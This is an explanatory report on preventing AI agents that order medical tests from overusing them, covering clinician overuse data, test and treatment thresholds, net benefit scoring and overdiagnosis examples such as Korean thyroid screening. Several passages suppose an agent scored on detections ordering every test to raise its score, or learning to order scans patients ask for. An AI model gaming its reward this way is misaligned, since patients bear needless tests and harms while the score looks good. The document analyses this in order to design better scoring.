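# Preventing overuse by AI agents that order tests and other actions

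## What ordering agents are and what counts as overuse

An ordering agent is an AI system that can start a test, treatment or other action, or queue one for a person to approve. The action may be a blood test, scan or prescription in medicine, or a block on an account at a bank. The agent overuses its authority when it places orders whose expected harm and cost exceed their expected benefit. Researchers have studied overuse by human clinicians for decades, and most of the evidence comes from that work.

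*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives an illustrative case of an agent in an emergency department. The agent reads the record of a 72-year-old with chest pain, an inconclusive electrocardiogram (ECG) and raised troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage. It lists a blocked heart artery, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta as possible causes. It retrieves the guidelines, checks recent scans and lab results, and looks for gaps, such as a missing D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots. It then has to choose between asking for the D-dimer and waiting, or going straight to a CT scan. It could also add a second scan for the aorta, because a tear is rare but deadly. The choice is hard because each test has some chance of finding something. The agent in this case only suggests next steps.

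An agent's authority level is how much it may do on its own. At the lowest level, it suggests an order and a clinician decides whether to enter it. At the next level, it fills in the order and queues it for someone to sign. At the highest level, it places the order without a signature, and a nurse draws the blood. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, contrast a human "in the loop", who checks the output and takes the final action, with a human "on the loop", who monitors the AI as it acts and takes over difficult cases. They compare the monitor to a school principal who hears of trouble only when a student is sent to the office. This kind of monitoring works only if the AI recognises which cases to pass on, and they think AI is much worse at that than at diagnosis.

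A bad habit also has larger effects when software places orders instead of only giving advice. A doctor who wants a scan has to think of it, find it in a menu, enter a reason and perhaps defend it to a radiologist. Each step takes time and gives the doctor a chance to drop the idea. Software that places orders has no such pauses unless someone builds them in, and it works in seconds at any hour. It also applies the same habit to every patient, whereas forty doctors have different habits and some of their errors offset each other. Suppose a department sees 200 people a day and its agent adds one unneeded test for every ten of them. That makes 7,300 unneeded tests a year, and a reviewer could easily miss the pattern in any single chart.

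### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse | Placing orders whose expected harm and cost exceed their expected benefit | Antibiotics for a common cold |
| Underuse | Failing to place orders whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and cost | Years without a blood-sugar test for a patient with diabetes |
| Low-value care | Medical services that bring little or no net benefit to the patients who get them | Routine scans for low back pain without warning signs |
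| False positive | A result that signals a condition the person does not have | A high D-dimer in a patient with no clot |
| Overdiagnosis | Correctly finding a condition that would never have harmed the person | A slow prostate cancer in a man who would have died of heart failure first |
| Incidental finding | An abnormality found while looking for something else | A CT scan for a lung clot that shows a small lump on an adrenal gland |
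| Cascade | The chain of further tests, visits and treatments that one order sets off | An ECG before minor surgery that leads to a stress test and a delayed operation |

The literature uses the term "overuse" loosely. *Understanding healthcare efficiency* (Bock, Vaassen and colleagues, 2025), the source of the back-pain example, found that overuse and low-value care overlap, and that definitions differ on whether cost counts. An older definition, repeated in *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare*, weighs only potential harm against potential benefit. For an ordering agent, the definition should include cost, because a blood test that does almost no harm to one patient can still overload a laboratory when software orders it for everyone. The word "expected" also matters, because a scan can be the right call even if it finds nothing, or overuse even if it finds a tumour by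 luck.

Overdiagnosis is easy to confuse with a false positive, but further testing can expose a false positive. When a D-dimer test wrongly suggests a clot, for example, the CT scan that follows shows clear vessels. When a biopsy finds a slow-growing prostate cancer, the cancer is real, and no further test can settle whether it would ever have hurt the man. Clinicians therefore manage harmless and dangerous cases alike, as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains, and overdiagnosed patients get the side effects, surgery and anxiety with no possible benefit. Hofmann (2017) says in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis* that the core of the problem is that nobody can tell whether a given patient is overdiagnosed.

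Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only across groups, by comparing people who had early testing with people who did not. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* cites research estimating that one in three breast cancers found by population screening is overdiagnosed, though other estimates are much lower. The same paper says that tests without a medical indication can also cause overdiagnosis outside screening programmes. According to *Screening and overdiagnosis*, high blood pressure, diabetes and osteoporosis can be overdiagnosed too, and the risk grows the earlier a test detects a condition.

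A more accurate agent would produce fewer false positives but might overdiagnose more patients. If the agent were scored on confirmed diagnoses, every overdiagnosed patient would count as a success.

### How much overuse there is among clinicians

All the figures here describe human ordering. *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems* (Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that low-value care wastes $76 billion to $100 billion a year in the United States. The reviewers who produced that estimate converted published estimates to annual 2019 dollars and combined them into a range, so any errors in the published estimates carry over.

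Adding up individual services gives a far smaller number. In *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, Kim and Fendrick (2025) searched a 5% random sample of 2018–2020 claims from traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, for 47 specific services. Scaled up to all of Medicare, these cost the programme $3.6 billion a year and patients another $0.8 billion. The criteria for counting a service as low-value were strict. For example, a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test in a man of 70 or over did not count if he had an earlier raised level or a personal or family history of prostate cancer. Kim and Fendrick also left out the follow-on care that these services led to. Their $4.4 billion total is best read as a minimum for a short list of services in one programme, which is compatible with a national total many times larger. Twenty of the 47 services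 made up 95% of the spending, which should make it easier to write limits for an agent.

Estimates of imaging overuse vary widely. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* (Jing, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review with a median overuse rate of 11.2% and other studies that put it at 20–50%. *Characterizing and quantifying low-value diagnostic imaging internationally* (Kjelle, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 370 studies of 84 kinds of examination, in which the share of inappropriate or unnecessary scans ranged from 2% to 100%. Those studies specifically looked for low-value imaging, so we can't infer much from the range about scans in general.

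Studies also measure overuse in different ways. Of those that Kjelle and colleagues reviewed, 213 measured yield, the share of orders that find what they were placed to find, and 137 assessed whether the scan changed the patient's treatment. In one study of MRI scans of the lower back, 93% of the referrals met the guidelines but only 13% of the scans showed anything to act on. Overuse was therefore 7% by the guidelines, but could be put at 87% by yield. The higher figure is surely too high, because a test that usually finds nothing can still be worth ordering when the rare finding is serious. CT scans after minor head injury turn up something relevant in only 2–7.4% of cases, but some of those findings will be bleeding in the brain.

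Estimates of laboratory test overuse also depend on the definition. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013) pooled 42 studies covering 1.6 million orders and found that 20.6% of the tests ordered were not indicated. The rate was 44.2% under criteria that required a clear reason for each test and 12.0% under criteria that required only the absence of a reason against it. At a patient's first evaluation, where the chest-pain agent works, 43.9% of tests were not indicated, compared with 7.4% of repeat tests.

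Zhi and colleagues also estimated that clinicians failed to order 44.8% of indicated tests, though the estimate rests on only eight studies. An agent that simply ordered fewer tests than doctors do would reduce overuse but probably increase underuse.

### Why clinicians over-order, and what an agent could inherit

German general practitioners mostly blame overuse on other people. In the survey *Is it really always only the others who are to blame?*, 76% named patients' expectations as a cause and 53% named defensive medicine, meaning orders placed to protect the doctor against a lawsuit. Only 13% named economic pressure on the doctor.

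Studies of what doctors do suggest that payment matters more, at least in the United States. The US military health system pays for surgery both in its own hospitals, where surgeons earn a salary, and in civilian hospitals that charge per operation. Schoenfeld and colleagues compared 304,908 operations and found that 35% of those in civilian hospitals were low-value, against 20% in military hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of an operation being low-value were still 41% higher in civilian hospitals. Among patients not on active duty, however, the adjusted odds were lower in civilian hospitals for two of the five types of operation studied.

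Fear of lawsuits seems to have a smaller effect. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examined care at military facilities, where active-duty patients could not sue. It found suggestive evidence that this immunity lowered inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, Frakes and Gruber traced much of the effect to fewer diagnostic tests.

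One cause of overuse is convenience. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* reports that orders rise when tests are easy to get, and Zhi and colleagues point to panels, which bundle many tests into a single order.

Ease applies fully to agents, since ordering takes the software almost no effort. The other causes of overuse could affect agents indirectly. Nobody can sue an agent, but Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, notes that hospitals could face major lawsuits if an agent contributes to a bad outcome. A developer worried about this may penalise a missed diagnosis far more heavily than an unnecessary test. An agent that learns from past records may also copy the defensive orders in them. The agent earns no fee, but a hospital paid for every scan has little reason to object to an agent that orders many. If an agent is trained on patients' ratings, it could learn to order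 the scans they ask for. These are inferences from human behaviour, and direct measurements on deployed agents are scarce.

The central hypothesis about ordering agents is that an agent will order too much if its developers score it on detection. Training pushes an agent to increase its reward, which is a score. If the reward gives credit for each condition found and subtracts nothing for tests, an extra test can raise the score but never lower it, so ordering everything maximizes the score. The opposite hypothesis is that an agent will order less than a doctor does, because it has no fear and earns no fees.

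The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) offers a rough human test of that second idea. Its clinicians draw salaries and have strong protection against malpractice suits, yet the Lown Institute's *More than 1 in 10 veterans receive low-value care in the VA* reports that overuse persists there. The institute's *Overuse in Medicare slow to change, study finds* reports that about a third of Medicare patients received low-value care in 2018. The two populations differ, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of fees and fear of lawsuits. Still, the VA result counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, because a good deal of overuse remains when most of both pressures are removed. A weaker form, that a well-scored agent would order less than a doctor who is paid per scan, is still open. Both hypotheses could be true for agents with different scores.

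### Ordering agents in late 2026

Many health organisations now run AI agents, but few of the publicly described agents choose tests. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. These figures cover agents of all kinds, and the survey's sponsor, Imprivata, sells digital security. Of the leaders surveyed, 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval, so a hospital's own list of its agents may be incomplete.

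Evidence on performance lags behind adoption. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a November review, found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

Epic, a major US supplier of electronic health records, already has an AI tool at the level of advice. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) describes Ergo Visit, which summarises records and guides clinicians through a visit, and is live at Ochsner Health in Louisiana. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the company is also exploring agents for routine visits. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027 but has not specified which clinical functions they will reach, according to *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026).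 Its choice of functions will determine whether an outside agent can only read a chart or can also place an order in it.

AI agents have gone further with prescriptions. In November, Amazon made agents that handle appointments and prescription refills generally available (Pennic, 2026, *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*). Utah has been piloting autonomous AI refills since January.

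Other agents handle the paperwork for an order that a clinician has already chosen. The leading example in OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) is an agent that takes a patient's details from the record and completes an insurer's authorisation request for an MRI scan. Hospitals can configure approvals and keep audit logs. Landi (2026) reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that CVS Health, Cigna, Abridge and Ambience are applying such agents to referrals and prior authorisations. Prior authorisation, the insurer's demand for a justification before it pays, is slow and widely disliked. But it is also one of the few hurdles left between wanting a scan and getting one, and Kim and Fendrick think careful use of it could deter unnecessary tests. An agent that makes the request effortless lowers that hurdle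 for both good and bad orders, even though it doesn't choose the tests.

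## Deciding when an order is worth placing

Whether a test is worth ordering depends on the probability that the patient has the disease, the accuracy of the test, and the good or harm that follows from each result. Doctors have had a method for calculating this since the 1970s, and it is the same whether a person or software places the order. Nearly all the evidence on how well the method works comes from human clinicians and patients. The example below uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

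### What a positive result means

Suppose an agent orders the same blood test for 1,000 patients, 10 of whom (1%) have the disease. The test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 90%. On average, 9.5 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy patients test positive, so 9.5 of the 108.5 positive results, or about 9%, are correct.

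Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single patient. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write it in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. A patient with a 1% chance of disease has odds of 1 to 99, which a positive result raises to 9.5 to 99, or about 9%. The same result raises a patient's chance from 20% to 70%. A negative result divides the odds by 18, which lowers the first patient's chance from 1% to about 0.06%.

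### The test threshold

Whether the test was worth ordering depends on what each outcome is worth. Let a true detection bring a benefit of 100 points, a false positive a harm of 5, and each test a cost of 0.5. The 5 points have to cover everything a false alarm sets off, including later scans and visits. For a patient whose probability of disease is p:

expected value = p × sensitivity × benefit − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × harm − cost

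For the 1,000 patients at 1%, that comes to 950 − 495 − 500 = −45 points. The agent would find nearly every case and still do slightly more harm than good. The test threshold is the probability at which the expected value is zero:

test threshold = [(1 − specificity) × harm + cost] / [(1 − specificity) × harm + sensitivity × benefit]

With these numbers, the threshold is (0.5 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 95), or about 1.05%. Böttcher and Felder (2025) derive the same formula in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. The cost of the test is half of the numerator, so a developer who left it out would halve the threshold.

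Now suppose that a third of the detections are overdiagnosed, at a harm of 20 points each. The average detection is then worth 60 points instead of 100 (two-thirds of 100, minus a third of 20), and the threshold rises to about 1.74%, even though the test is as accurate as before.

An agent scored only on detections has no reason to skip a test, so it behaves as if the threshold were zero. The table gives totals for 1,000 tested patients at four levels of risk.

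| Probability of disease | Detections | Net points | Net points if a third are overdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.9 | −809 | −885 |
| 1% | 9.5 | −45 | −425 |
| 1.5% | 14.25 | +433 | −138 |
| 3% | 28.5 | +1,865 | +725 |

Real tests have very different thresholds. Böttcher and Felder analysed two blood markers and an ultrasound scan for prostate cancer, alone and in combination. If treatment does 2.85 times as much good to an ill man as harm to a healthy one, as they assumed, testing is worthwhile only when the probability of cancer is between 12% and 63%. A German man's ten-year probability is 0.4% at age 45 and 6.7% at 75, so on this assumption the tests aren't worthwhile for men of any age. For men over 65, testing would become reasonable only if the benefit of treatment were more than ten times the harm.

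By contrast, the calculation favors testing for bowel cancer. The stool test costs $19, Böttcher and Felder put the benefit of treatment at $75,000, and 96.4% of healthy people test negative. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, their figures imply a test threshold of about 0.3%, well below the risk of about 2% at age 80. The difference comes partly from the bowel test's greater accuracy and partly from the assumed ratio of benefit to harm. A hospital therefore can't give an agent a single threshold for all cancer tests.

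### Testing, treating or doing neither

Besides choosing whether to test, a clinician can treat without testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a lower "testing" threshold and an upper "test-treatment" threshold to cover these options. The clinician should withhold both test and treatment below the lower threshold, and treat without testing above the upper one.

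To apply this to the example, let everyone who tests positive get the treatment, so that 100 is the benefit of treating an ill patient and 5 is the harm of treating a healthy one. If no test existed, treatment would pay above a probability of harm / (harm + benefit), which is 5/105 or about 4.8%. With the test available, the upper threshold is:

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × harm − cost] / [specificity × harm + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit]

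That is (4.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 + 5), or about 42%, so the agent should test patients whose pretest probability is between 1.05% and 42%. Testing a patient at 60% is also overuse, but it is easy to miss because most of those tests come back positive, which makes the agent's yield look excellent.

A test isn't worth ordering when its result can't change the treatment decision. If a patient has a 60% chance of having the disease, a negative result lowers it to about 8%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold at which treatment is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.2%, a positive result raises it to only about 2%, which is too low to treat.

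Decision theorists call the expected gain from deciding with a result, compared with deciding without it, the value of information. For a patient below 4.8%, who would otherwise go untreated, it is:

value of information = p × sensitivity × benefit − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × harm

For a patient above 4.8%, who would otherwise get the treatment, it is:

value of information = (1 − p) × specificity × harm − p × (1 − sensitivity) × benefit

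If either formula gives a negative number, the value of information is zero, because the clinician would do better to ignore the result. An order is worth placing when the value of information exceeds the cost of the test. For a patient at 1%, the value is 0.455 points, just below the test's cost of 0.5. It peaks at about 4 points for a patient at 4.8%, where the choice between treating and not treating is closest.

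One simple check is to have the agent record, before it places an order, what will follow a positive result and what will follow a negative one. If the two entries match, the order needs some other justification. The entries should cover more than drugs and surgery, since a result may also determine whether a patient goes home or whether relatives need testing.

A large shift in belief is easily mistaken for a valuable result. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes ACTMED, a research system in which a language model simulates the possible results of each available test. The system suggests the test with the largest expected shift in the probability of disease, taking cost into account, and a clinician reviews the suggestion. It stops when no remaining test is likely to move the probability far enough towards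 a decision line. This gives it a stopping rule, which a score based on detections lacks. But the line is fixed at 50%, which is right only if a missed case and an unneeded treatment are equally bad, and in the worked example it should be 4.8%.

### Net benefit: scoring many orders at once

Someone who audits an agent needs a score for thousands of decisions. Vickers and Elkin proposed one in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to read it. The score is called net benefit:

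net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would want to act. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. That doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

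The unit is true positives. In the worked example, the threshold for acting is 4.8%, so w is 1/20, and 1,000 tests give 9.5 − 99/20 = 4.55. Before subtracting the burden of the test itself, the testing does as much good as finding 4.55 cases with no false alarms. Vickers and colleagues set that burden by asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 200, the deduction is 1/200 per patient, or 5 per 1,000. The total is then −0.45 true positives, which at 100 points each matches the earlier −45 points.

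If the threshold is set to zero, w is also zero, so false positives drop out of the formula and only detections count. Scoring an agent on detections alone therefore implies that no number of false alarms could outweigh one missed case. Few people who write such a score would agree with that if asked.

The choice of threshold can also change which of two policies has the higher net benefit. In an invented example, Vickers and colleagues consider men with a raised PSA level, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer, and a second test with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a threshold of 10%, doing a biopsy only on men who test positive on the second test has a net benefit of 3 per 100 men, and doing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 2%, doing a biopsy on everyone has the higher net benefit, about 8 per 100 men compared with about 4. An agent that orders a biopsy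 for every such man is therefore overusing biopsies if the threshold is 10% but behaving sensibly if it is 2%.

The same example accounts for overdiagnosis by counting only high-grade cancer as a true positive, so a biopsy that finds a harmless low-grade cancer counts against the agent. This works when doctors can tell the dangerous form of a disease from the harmless one, but they often can't. General accuracy scores, such as the Brier score, don't help here. The Brier score measures how far predicted probabilities fall from what happened, and *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues that it doesn't show which test or model would benefit patients more.

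### Who sets the harms

To use any of these formulas, someone must state how bad a false positive is compared with a missed case. People often make that choice without noticing. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised against testing for stable coronary artery disease when its probability was below 15%. The society reasoned that about 15% of test results are wrong, so below that probability, not testing leads to fewer mistakes. Böttcher and Felder point out that this reasoning leaves out the cost and harm of testing. It also assumes that an unneeded treatment is exactly as bad as a missed one. A developer who used the 15% threshold in an agent would be building in that assumption too.

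Clinicians' stated thresholds can be far from the calculated ones, so asking clinicians is not enough to set a threshold. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found five studies of when to start tuberculosis treatment under uncertainty. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the drugs put the threshold at around a 2–3% probability of tuberculosis. Most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%, so following their intuition would lead to less treatment than using the calculated threshold.

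Clinicians may treat less readily than the formula recommends because they feel worse about a death caused by an unneeded treatment than about a death from untreated disease. In a Rwandan study of 28 health workers, the calculated threshold for treating rose from 2.8% to 11.9% once it included cost and regret. It isn't clear whether regret is a bias to remove or a value to respect. An agent that followed the plain formula would treat many people whose doctors would not, and whoever authorizes it to do so should know this in advance.

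Nixon and colleagues think the need to assign a value to every harm beforehand is the main reason so few doctors use the method. Their alternative starts with the probability, p, that the case is real. Acting is right only if failing to act on a real case is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as acting needlessly. In their example, a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics would make sense only if leaving a real case untreated were at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues judged that it wasn't, and current guidelines also recommend against treatment. A clinician who has to approve an agent's order could probably judge whether one error is that much worse than the other, but would struggle to score each outcome.

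When an agent acts alone, someone still has to write the ratio down. The hospital, or whoever else is responsible for the patients, should do this, because if the ratio exists only in a developer's scoring code, nobody else can dispute it.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Human clinicians tend to overestimate the probability of disease. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care clinicians. One scenario described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no specific risk factors for breast cancer. The median estimate of the probability that she had it was 5%, while the evidence supports 0.2–0.3%. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate was 50%, while the evidence supports 3–9%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*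 reports the same pattern among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

Nixon and colleagues interpret the clinicians' answers more charitably. The clinicians may have been reporting how ready they were to act, which combines the chance of disease with the harm of missing it. In the breast cancer scenario, this would mean they considered a missed case about 17 times worse than a false alarm, which is quite reasonable.

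The explanation fails for another question in the same survey. Morgan and colleagues asked about an unnamed disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A person with a positive result has a 2% chance of being ill, but the median answer was 95%. By Nixon and colleagues' formula, the clinicians would have had to consider a missed case about 930 times worse than a false alarm to give that answer. Most of them probably just ignored how rare the disease was.

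An agent that learned its probabilities from clinicians' estimates could make the same error. In the worked example, raising a patient's estimated probability from 0.25% to 5% changes the decision from a clear "don't test" to a clear "test". Learning from recorded outcomes is safer, but the agent still needs accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking of patients by risk. Vickers and colleagues imagine a model whose predictions have all been divided by ten. It ranks patients as well as before, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer now appears to have a 4% risk and goes without a biopsy.

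Being uncertain about a patient's risk is less of a problem than consistently overestimating or underestimating it. Below the treatment threshold, the expected value of a test rises in a straight line with the probability of disease, so only the average probability matters. An agent that thinks a patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4% should use 2.25% and order the test. Mistakes also lose little when the risk is near the level at which testing becomes worthwhile. Testing a patient with no chance of disease loses 1 point, while failing to test a patient at 4% loses 2.8 points. But patients with almost no chance of disease can vastly outnumber those at 4%, so unnecessary tests can lose more in total.

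The standard formulas have weaknesses, some of which lead to too little testing. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that one cause is treating every test as a plain yes or no. Many tests return a number, and the best cut-off for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. A formula with one fixed cut-off undervalues these tests and sets the threshold for ordering them too high. Böttcher and Felder assume that tests err independently once the patient's true state is known. If two tests tend to be wrong about the same people, an agent using their formula will overestimate how much the second test adds.

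### What reassurance is worth

Doctors often order a test to reassure a worried patient they believe is well. The formulas so far give no points for the reassurance a true negative provides. In the worked example, a credit of about 1.1 points for each healthy patient who gets a normal result would be enough to justify testing even people with no chance of disease. That is only about a ninetieth of what a detection earns, so anyone who proposes such a credit should have evidence for it.

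Rolfe and Burton pooled 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill (I.M. Matters, 2013) and found that testing had no overall effect on worry about illness, general anxiety or whether symptoms persisted. The result on worry comes from only three trials, and its margin of error allows for a moderate benefit. Testing did seem to prevent about one later appointment for every 20 patients tested. The Incidental Economist cites an estimate that preventing one $100 visit this way costs $4,000 to $16,000 in tests. Training practitioners to explain back pain to their patients had a similar effect, preventing one visit for every 17 patients.

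TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* notes that these trials covered patients in general practice and outpatient clinics with a 0.5–3% chance of serious disease. None took place in emergency departments. In *Patient-centred outcomes of imaging tests*, patients do describe relief after a clear scan, but also anxiety before it and while waiting for the result. A fair default for an agent that sees low-risk outpatients is to not count reassurance as a benefit of testing and to let a clinician make exceptions.

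### Patients who want different things

Even a well-chosen set of harms describes an average patient, and people differ a lot. Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, asked 250 women in England and Wales to choose between imaginary screening tests and no screening. On average, the women would accept about 205 false positives, or 2.35 overdiagnosed cancers, to prevent one death. The researchers had told them that about 3% of false positives lead to unnecessary surgery, so 205 would mean about six unnecessary operations. Yet almost 40% of the women leaned towards no screening. The choices were hypothetical, since no existing ovarian screening test reduces deaths.

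People disagree even more sharply about overdiagnosis. For *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues surveyed the public about breast, prostate and bowel cancer. The University of Oxford reports that up to 7% of respondents would accept no overdiagnosis, while up to 14% would accept it for the entire population. Some of this disagreement may reflect confusion. In a survey described in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, at least half the women said they would always attend screening, even if it overdiagnosed six cancers for each death it prevented, but only 33% of participants could pick out the correct definition of overdiagnosis.

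Other patients understand what they are giving up when they decline a test. In *Bayesian reasoning in health care*, Bello (2026) describes declining MRI scans of the head and neck after a diagnosis of positional vertigo, a common and harmless cause of dizziness. Bello, who has an anxiety disorder, judged that a dangerous cause was very unlikely and that finding a meaningless abnormality could cause months of distress.

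Differences like these can determine whether an order is right. Suppose two patients both have a 1% chance of the disease in the worked example. One would hardly be bothered by a false alarm and puts its harm at 2 points, which gives a test threshold of 0.7%. The other would lose weeks of sleep and puts it at 20, which gives a threshold of 2.6%. Only the first should have the test. An agent with one fixed threshold would make the wrong decision for one of them, so in close cases it should ask the patient how bad a false alarm would be, or pass the decision to someone who can ask.

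## Choosing what to score the agent on

The number of cases found is the obvious score for an agent that orders tests. A hospital can count diagnoses from its own records within weeks, and most people think finding disease is what tests are for. People can also blame someone for a missed cancer, but few trace the harm of an unneeded test back to the order. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, connect heavy testing with the belief that somebody must be at fault whenever a person falls ill or dies early.

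A detection count is a measurable proxy for the real goal of helping patients. Waite and colleagues describe a six-level scale for judging scans that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991. From lowest to highest, the levels are: image quality, accuracy, effect on diagnosis, effect on treatment, benefit to the patient and benefit to society. Most radiology studies stay at the lower levels and rely on the assumption that accurate results benefit patients. Scoring an agent on detections relies on the same assumption.

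### How detection parts from benefit

Because of lead-time bias, a scan can raise five-year survival without lengthening anyone's life. If a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whatever anyone does, he survives for three years after a diagnosis from symptoms at 67, but for ten years if a scan finds it at 60. He counts as a five-year survivor only with the scan, though he dies at the same age either way.

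Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours are visible on scans for longer before they cause symptoms. Suppose 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing cancers become visible on scans in a region each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. At any moment, about 100 fast and 400 slow cancers are visible but not yet causing symptoms. Slow cancers would therefore make up 80% of those found in a single round of scans, although they are only half of new cases. Patients diagnosed through scans would outlive the others on average, even if treatment did nothing.

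Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which the disease would never have caused symptoms. If 50 of 100 cancer patients die within five years, five-year survival is 50%. If testing adds 100 people with harmless cancers, survival rises to 75%, even though the same 50 people die.

Together, these effects can create a loop. More testing raises the number of recorded cases, which looks like an epidemic and prompts more testing. Survival rates rise too, which makes early detection seem to work. People treated for harmless cancers may also believe the test saved them and recommend it to others.

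An agent could enter the same loop if it estimated risk from its hospital's own records. In the worked example from the previous section, testing was worthwhile above a 1.05% probability of disease. If counting harmless cases raised the recorded rate from 0.8% to 1.2%, the agent would start testing people it shouldn't test. Deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population are a safer check than survival, because earlier diagnosis doesn't change that figure unless it changes when people die.

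### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

The clearest example of the loop comes from tests ordered by people. South Korea began a national screening programme in 1999 that did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra, usually for $30 to $50. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis was 15 times higher in 2011 than in 1993. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, while deaths stayed at a few hundred a year.

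Nearly all of these patients were treated, and about two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed, which means taking hormone tablets for life. Among more than 15,000 surgical patients in insurance records, 11% developed a lack of parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium, and 2% had vocal cord paralysis.

Ahn and Welch reported in a 2015 follow-up that thyroid cancer operations fell by about 35% within a year after a group of doctors publicly warned against the screening in 2014. A real rise in dangerous cancers, offset by better treatment, would not explain why operations fell so soon after the warning, though it could also have kept deaths flat.

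An agent evaluated on confirmed cancers would have scored very well in South Korea, and its score would not have reflected the harm from surgery.

### The dispute over breast cancer

Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from almost none to about a third. *Effect of Three Decades of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Incidence* (Bleyer and Welch, 2012) compared US cancer rates before and after screening became common. Early-stage cancers rose by 122 per 100,000 women, while late-stage cancers fell by only 8. If screening had only found dangerous cancers sooner, late-stage cancers should have fallen by about as much as early-stage cancers rose. After adjustments, Bleyer and Welch concluded that 31% of the breast cancers diagnosed in 2008 were overdiagnosed.

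That estimate depends on how many cancers would have appeared without screening. If breast cancer was becoming more common anyway, some of the extra early cases were dangerous, and screening prevented more late-stage cases than the fall of 8 suggests. A 2012 European review by Puliti and colleagues found estimates of only 1–10% in studies that adjusted for lead time and women's underlying risk. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about 15% of the cancers found by screening every two years from age 50 to 74 were overdiagnosed. The studies divide by different totals, so their percentages aren't fully comparable.

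Some doctors think the concern about overdiagnosis is overblown. In an opinion piece, *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis*, the surgeon Grannis (2026) points out that a new screening programme should raise recorded cases at first, because it finds cancers that would otherwise have been found years later. Grannis adds that US deaths from the commonly screened cancers have fallen steadily since 1990, and that doctors can now monitor many slow-growing cancers instead of operating.

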